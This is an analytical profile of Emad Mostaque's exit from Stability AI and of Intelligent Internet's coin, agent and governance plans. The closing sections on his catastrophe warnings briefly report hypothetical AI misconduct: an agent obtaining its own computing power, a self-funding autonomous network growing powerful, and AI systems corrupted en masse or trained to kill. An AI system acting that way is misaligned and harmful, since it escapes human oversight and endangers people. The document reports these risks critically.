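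Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October 2023, but this is weaker evidence of a quarrel. People familiar with the matter attributed it to a conflict of interest, because the chipmaker Intel was investing in Stability and Coatue owned a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. Intel lent Stability just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, according to Bergen and Metz. The Decoder puts the amount at $20 million. Intel may have paid in instalments, since two people familiar with the deal said part of the money depended on Stability using Intel's processors. Stability denied that any capital it had received came with such a condition. With costs of $8 million a month, $50 million would last about six months and $20 million less than three.

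On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership, calling for Mostaque to step down and for the company to negotiate a sale. It blamed him for the departure of several senior managers and for the company's weak finances. It also asked what Stability had paid Mostaque, Qureshi, Trowbridge and another executive, Peter O'Donoghue, and wanted board members from outside management to approve any future bonuses. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments. Joseph Jacks, another investor, defended him as "a visionary" whose "shitty investors" had tried to force him out of his own company.

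Stability looked for a buyer, approaching Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, and Jasper, which makes marketing software. Cohere declined to talk. A Stability spokesperson said publicly that the company was "not trying to sell". After Bloomberg reported the letter in November, customers and investors also knew that one of Stability's largest backers wanted its chief executive gone.

### Staff departures

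Coatue had a point about the managers. Stability had recruited researchers from larger technology companies, and Bloomberg had already reported in August 2023 that several senior hires had left quickly because of a disorganised culture. Mostaque instead blamed a "clash of cultures", telling Mathews and Garfinkle that he had picked some of the leaders badly and that the company had fired them.

Ed Newton-Rex, who led the work on Stability's audio model, resigned in late 2023 because he disagreed with the company's position on using copyrighted work as training data, not because of management.

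Losing the core team behind Stable Diffusion was more serious. Stability did not own the original model, so the researchers were among its main advantages over anyone else who downloaded it. They had resigned in frustration by the end of March 2024, according to The Decoder's summary of Forbes. Former staff from its Freiburg office, including Robin Rombach, founded the competitor Black Forest Labs that year.

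### The resignation

Stability announced late on 22 March 2024 that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. The company said he was leaving to pursue decentralised AI, in which many separate groups, rather than a few large companies, build and run models. Mostaque wrote that "the concentration of power in AI is bad for us all", according to VentureBeat, and that stepping down was his own decision. He also wrote that his shares gave him a majority of votes and full control of the board, as Silicon Republic reported.

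Press accounts give more weight to the investors' role. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) places the resignation in the context of his quarrels with investors and the wave of senior departures. The Decoder, again citing Forbes, reports that he stepped down only after his backers united against him.

Mostaque was right that he controlled the company. Before he gave up his controlling stake later in 2024, British company filings showed that he owned at least 75% of the shares, according to Bloomberg (2024). Hodes's figures are consistent with this. If Mostaque began with 70%, bought Hodes's 15%, and then sold about a tenth of the company to new investors, he would have had roughly 76%. Without Hodes's shares, he would still have had a majority, about 63%. After the investors left the boardroom, the other directors were O'Donoghue, Trowbridge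 and O'Shaughnessy, two of whom worked for him. Coatue asked him to leave in October and he was still there in March, which fits his statement that there was no way to remove him.

But he could not use his votes to make anyone lend to the company, buy it or work for it. He had failed to raise a large round, his two main investors had turned against him, and the researchers who had made the company famous were leaving. His own comments also suggest that he was worn down by the job, rather than leaving purely on principle. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and that he had been thinking of leaving for about a month. Elsewhere he described himself as "a bit of a weird CEO that folk didn't like". A former employee said Mostaque had sometimes told investors he would step down, long before he did.

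Mostaque's concern about concentrated power may well have been sincere, since he had promoted open models from the start and later founded a company devoted to them. But it does not explain the timing, because as majority owner he could have pursued the same goal at Stability. Most likely he chose to resign, as he says, but did so because the investors' opposition and the shortage of money had left him few good reasons to stay. No public evidence shows what finally led him to leave.

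### Stability AI under Prem Akkaraju

In June 2024 Stability appointed Prem Akkaraju, former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. It raised about $80 million from investors including Sean Parker, an early backer of Facebook. That December Akkaraju said the company had "no debt" and "triple digit growth", but would not disclose its revenue, according to *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* (Hays, 2024). Such growth is easier from a small base, and Stability's revenue in 2023 had been small. Coatue and Lightspeed invested again, and Coatue returned to the board. This suggests the two firms had lost confidence in Mostaque more than in the company, although the new managers had also cleared its debts.

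Akkaraju has turned the company towards tools for film, music, games and advertising. On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced a further $76 million in funding, bringing the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million, more than twice the 2022 round. The investors included the games publisher Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. Coatue's co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board. The company had recently released a family of music models with open weights, trained entirely on licensed recordings. It did not disclose its new valuation, and the copyright cases over its earlier models continue, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*.

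## What is Mostaque building at Intelligent Internet, and why?

About three weeks after resigning from Stability AI, Mostaque registered a new company in England, L42 Ltd, which trades as Intelligent Internet. He gave his reasons in an early 2026 podcast interview, Shapira's *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. He had come to expect that AI would soon teach children, manage people's health and help run the courts, and that a few companies with the wrong incentives would control it. He wanted to build "AI for the public" and leave AI filmmaking to others.

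By December 2024 Mostaque had an outline of the project, which he discussed with Nathan Labenz in *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Large computing centres would store common knowledge and train models, smaller ones would adapt the models to fields such as health care, and personal assistants would run on people's own devices. A new cryptocurrency would help pay for the project. Labenz said he planned to buy a few tokens because he wanted it to succeed, not because he hoped for a profit.

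### The plan of July 2025

Mostaque published the full plan on 24 July 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*. His *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)* has four steps: create a currency that pays for useful AI work, use it to give everyone an AI agent, link the agents so that people can tackle large problems together, and build everything on open data. His longer *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* gives the details.

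Under Intelligent Internet's plan, each person would create one account on their own device, without showing identification, and receive an agent that only they control. The agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, would split a job into parts and hand them to other agents, recording every step. Companies called National Champions, eventually at least one per country, would run the large computers and have to give each citizen a minimum amount of AI use every day. People could get more by proving that they are a unique human or by lending their device's processing power.

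The models would learn from public datasets that software had cleaned and human reviewers had spot-checked. The network would record a digital fingerprint of each dataset and model on a shared ledger, so anyone who downloaded a copy could check that nobody had altered it. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the data is accurate, so the network would still need the human reviewers to check for errors.

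### Foundation Coin and Proof of Benefit

The ledger would start as a modified copy of Bitcoin's software. Bitcoin's computers compete to solve arbitrary puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects new coins. Mostaque wants to replace the puzzles with AI work that helps people. His earlier token, Anacoin, was similarly meant to pay people for adding to a religious reference work.

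Under Proof of Benefit, a Champion would earn coins by answering users' requests, training models, cleaning data or coordinating agents. Testing software would score the work, and the Champion would issue a receipt containing the score and a fingerprint of the results. Champions would take turns proposing blocks, each containing exactly one receipt. If the score cleared a set threshold and Champions holding at least two-thirds of the deposits signed the block, the network would create new coins. Any Champion could dispute a receipt. Automated checkers would then rerun the test, and a Champion that had cheated would lose part of its deposit.

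Each block would create 50 coins at first, and the amount would halve after every 210,000 blocks. The total therefore approaches 21 million:

$$210{,}000 \times 50 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 21{,}000{,}000$$

Bitcoin also halves every 210,000 blocks, so Mostaque's coin would halve twice as fast, as he says it does, only if its blocks came twice as fast. He expects just over 99% of the coins to exist within about twelve years, which would take a new block every four to five minutes, compared with Bitcoin's ten.

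The launch software would set the initial thresholds for what counts as a benefit. A fifteen-seat Oracle Council could later change them with ten votes. An AI agent would hold each seat and run tests and simulations before voting, and human overseers would sign the final decision.

Mostaque has described two different plans for the project's money. In the whitepaper, a share of new coins and fees would go to a treasury, which would destroy some of the coins and spend the rest on grants. He left both the share and the split undecided. He promised more in a podcast interview, which *Moonshots EP 184* (2025) dates to the day he published the plan. According to Coconote's transcript, *Intelligent Internet Vision and AI Disruption*, he said all the proceeds from coin sales would go to supercomputers for problems such as cancer, autism, multiple sclerosis and ageing. Asked who would choose the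 first problems, Mostaque said, "We're just deciding, but then we're open to input." He expected to hand the choice to the community after about 18 months.

### What Intelligent Internet has released

In that interview Mostaque also said of the coin that "we've been mining it". He may have meant an internal trial, because nine months later there was still no coin, ledger or public test network, according to Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*, a cryptocurrency review from April 2026. Nothing suggests that the coin or the network had launched by early December 2026. By the time of the review, the company had not named any Champions or disclosed any funding. The review put its staff at about 18, while Mostaque had spoken of a team of about 40.

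He has kept developing the Champions. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), a May interview, he said he was launching them in several countries with $1 of capital each. By July, according to Issa's *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026), he was proposing a British one valued at £1 and exploring whether to give 1% of its shares each year to the children born in the country.

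Intelligent Internet has released AI software, but the coin does not exist yet. By April 2026 the company had published nine open-weight models and twenty open datasets. The table shows the results it reports for its best-known releases.

| Release | What it does | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Agent | Carries out long tasks such as writing software | 61.8% on Terminal Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line | Anthropic's Claude Code: 58.0% |
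| II-Medical-8B (updated version) | Answers medical questions | 46.8% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations | Google's MedGemma-27B, more than three times the size: about the same |
| II-Search-4B | Searches for information to answer questions | 91.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions | The Alibaba model it builds on: 76.8% |

II-Agent is a framework that runs on other companies' models, so its score partly reflects those models' abilities. Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* lists Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as the choices in II-Agent's web version.

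The medical model is small enough to run on a home computer, which is an achievement because it lets more people use it. Mostaque has said it outperforms doctors, who he says score 15% on HealthBench. But that test grades written replies, which are only a small part of a doctor's job. He was more careful in September 2025, when he told Labenz "we don't think it's good enough yet".

The company's models also fall short of Mostaque's own standard of openness. In December 2024 he warned that people were relying on Alibaba's Qwen models although nobody knew "what's inside" them. II-Medical-8B is a version of Qwen that the company trained further. He said in July 2025 that he would use it to prepare data and then train a replacement from scratch, but in April 2026 all the company's models were still based on Qwen. Users can inspect the training data that Intelligent Internet added, but not the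 data Alibaba used.

Other projects are harder to judge. In October 2025 Mostaque and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced SAGE, a system to advise governments on policy. It had not shipped by April, but Mostaque told Shapira that dozens of countries wanted to use it and that he would release it openly in September 2026. The company has also announced Logos, an AI system that it says has found a simpler basis for Einstein's special relativity.

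### Would the coin work?

Mostaque expects critics to say that "governance cannot scale", that people will game the agents and that the big technology companies are too powerful. He replies in the *Master Plan* that sceptics said the same about private rockets and electric cars. This doesn't answer the objections, since sceptics were also right about many ventures that failed.

The whitepaper's safeguards work better against faked work than against useless work. Rerunning the tests should catch a Champion that claims credit for work it never did, and the threat of losing its deposit gives it a reason not to lie. But the tests measure only how well the work was done, so a Champion could open thousands of accounts, have them ask pointless questions and collect coins for answering. Mostaque would hold accounts without proof of identity to the daily minimum, but that would not limit the number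 of fake accounts. At worst, companies would burn electricity on useless work to earn coins, as they do with Bitcoin. A block also creates the same number of coins whether its receipt barely passes or describes a medical breakthrough, so the most beneficial work would earn no extra reward.

The Champions would both earn the coins and vote on whether receipts were valid. Mostaque assumes that Champions holding at least two-thirds of the deposits are honest, but there would be only twelve at launch, so a few large ones could collude.

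It is also unclear why anyone would hold the coin. Mostaque told the Moonshots hosts that funding good causes would increase trust in it, and that investors and governments want high-quality digital assets. Network fees and the deposits required of Champions would also create some practical demand, since both would be paid in the coin. Mostaque overstates the coin's backing when he calls each one "collateralized" by AI work, because a lender can seize collateral but a coin's owner cannot recover the computing that went into it. Since the models and the daily minimum of AI are free, most people could benefit from the project without buying a coin. Its price would then depend heavily on speculators and on supporters like Labenz.

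### The Last Economy

Mostaque explains his economic reasons for the project in *The Last Economy*, a book he published in the summer of 2025. He argues that thinking has always been scarce, which is why educated and skilled workers earn more, and he says AI makes it cheap. Once a machine can do a job for less than it costs to feed a person, he predicts, companies will stop paying people to do it, and most people will lose their main source of income.

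He uses interest rates to show how this would happen. When a central bank cuts rates, companies borrow more cheaply, expand and hire, so the money reaches households as wages. Mostaque expects companies to spend the borrowed money on AI processors instead. The economy could then grow while most people's income fell.

Mostaque bases this on what he calls intelligence theory. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, recorded with Labenz in 2025, he said that the systems that last are those with the best internal model of the world. They keep down the sum of prediction errors, model complexity and the effort of updating the model. AI training reduces prediction errors in a similar way, so he expects AI to outcompete people and firms. Labenz objected that a rock lasts for a thousand years without predicting anything. Mostaque replied that the theory covers only systems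 that act and adapt. But even for those systems, economic success depends on law, ownership and trust as well as good prediction.

His remedy is a second currency, Culture Credits, which people would receive for being human. Each country would issue its own credits and back them with a reserve of Foundation Coins, which could make people's income unstable. Mostaque has not chosen a reserve requirement, but suppose a country had to hold coins worth 20% of its credits. It could back $100 million of credits with $20 million of coins. If the coin's price halved, the reserve would support only $50 million of credits. Under the whitepaper's rules, the country would have to raise fees, borrow or restrict new credits, possibly just when people needed them most.

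### The thousand-day forecast

Mostaque expects the change to come in "the next thousand days or so". The book came out after the plan of 24 July 2025 and before his September interview with Labenz, so the thousand days would end between April and June 2028. In July 2026 he again spoke of "a thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant", which would move the date to April 2029.

Mostaque told Shapira that a company would be able to copy an office worker's skills from their messages and documents and run the copy for perhaps $10 a month. This prediction is narrower than mass unemployment. People might keep their jobs anyway, because employers dislike firing them, and public sector jobs would be the safest. Employment figures alone therefore couldn't disprove his prediction.

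In a May 2026 interview, Mostaque said that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by $14 billion in a month to $44 billion, so customers are spending heavily on AI. One of his hosts that month said he had done more coding in four months with AI agents than in the previous twenty years. Shapira, a software engineer, said that Anthropic's coding agent still needed his judgment a few times a day, though he felt that this was going away. Both men are enthusiasts, and both were still choosing the goals and checking the results, so neither had become irrelevant. Their experience is consistent with AI greatly increasing what skilled people can do, which may still mean fewer jobs for others.

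The economist Tyler Cowen expects much less. Labenz cited his estimate that AI could add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. After a thousand days, that would make the economy only about 1.4% larger than it would have been without AI. Mostaque replied that people are slow to change their minds about big events, as they were when COVID-19 began to spread, and that most were judging AI by outdated models. This might explain why people underestimate the technology, but Cowen's estimate is about how fast the economy can adopt it. Mostaque conceded that "technology takes a while to diffuse", which is a good reason to doubt his deadline.

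His argument also depends on computing becoming plentiful. Dave Blundin, one of the Moonshots hosts, pointed out that the world had about 20 million AI processors for 8 billion people, and predicted that processors would always be scarce. If so, companies would use them where they earn the most, leaving other work to people even if AI could do it better. Mostaque thinks efficient models will remove this limit, and he expected the price of AI output to fall a hundredfold within a year.

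### His warnings about catastrophe

Mostaque has warned about AI since he was running Stability. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He told Shapira that the field needed a break and that there had been no public discussion. He also thought he was the only AI chief executive to sign apart from Elon Musk, who had not yet started his AI company. The pause would have had little effect on Stability, since its language models were far weaker than GPT-4. That May he made his remark to the BBC about AI controlling humanity. He also signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

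By December 2024, Mostaque had put his P(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at 50%. He repeated the figure in several interviews in 2026, calling it "a coin toss" in July.

The figure is more a rough expression of alarm than a calculation. He set no time limit on it, and he often defends it by saying that the outcome will be either ruin or abundance, but two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. His examples of what could go wrong are more useful. A faulty software update could turn a billion household robots on their owners. A single attack could corrupt many AI systems at once because companies train them on similar data. Militaries could teach AI to kill.

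### Why build open AI anyway?

Mostaque said in 2024 that the risk of doom is probably higher than 50% without AI, because people are handling the world's problems badly on their own. On that view, stopping AI development would be unsafe too, and what matters is who builds the technology and how. He proposes giving people and governments AI that they can inspect, and a variety of models, so that one flaw could not make them all fail. "The only thing that can stop a bad AI is a good AI," he said in July 2026. Safety has become a larger part of his case for open release, which at Stability had been mostly about access and creativity.

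The strongest part of this case is that a hospital relying on a closed model cannot inspect it to learn what its maker trained it to do. Mostaque wants open AI for regulated services such as health, education and finance, but told the Moonshots hosts that openness matters much less for the rest. A small medical model trained on selected data is less dangerous than a system that can do almost anything.

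Critics of Stable Diffusion's release objected that nobody can recall an open model, and this objection is more serious for AI that could help someone cause mass harm. The emergency switch described in the whitepaper stops the ledger but not the models people have already downloaded. Good AI can protect against bad AI only where defence is about as easy as attack. That may hold for software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. It is much less likely to hold for biological weapons, because someone can release a virus long before others can make and distribute a vaccine.

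Mostaque's own views make the objection harder to dismiss. He told Shapira that a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a powerful home computer, may be enough for an AI "takeoff" once it has lasting memory and works with others. If he is right, being small doesn't make an open model safe. He replies that weights have already spread around the world and governments will struggle to stop them, which is a reason to think restrictions won't work but doesn't show that releasing more models is safe.

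He has also said that runaway AI worries him more in decentralised projects than in the large laboratories, because it could spread very quickly there. He gave the example of an agent that could already obtain its own computing power. In early 2026 he warned Shapira that an autonomous network able to issue its own money, "Bitcoin but with a brain", could become as powerful as Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos within five to ten years. Intelligent Internet itself plans a network that issues its own money and lets AI agents vote on its rules. Its main protections are the human overseers who sign the council's decisions and the emergency switch, which Mostaque would also give to AI agents.
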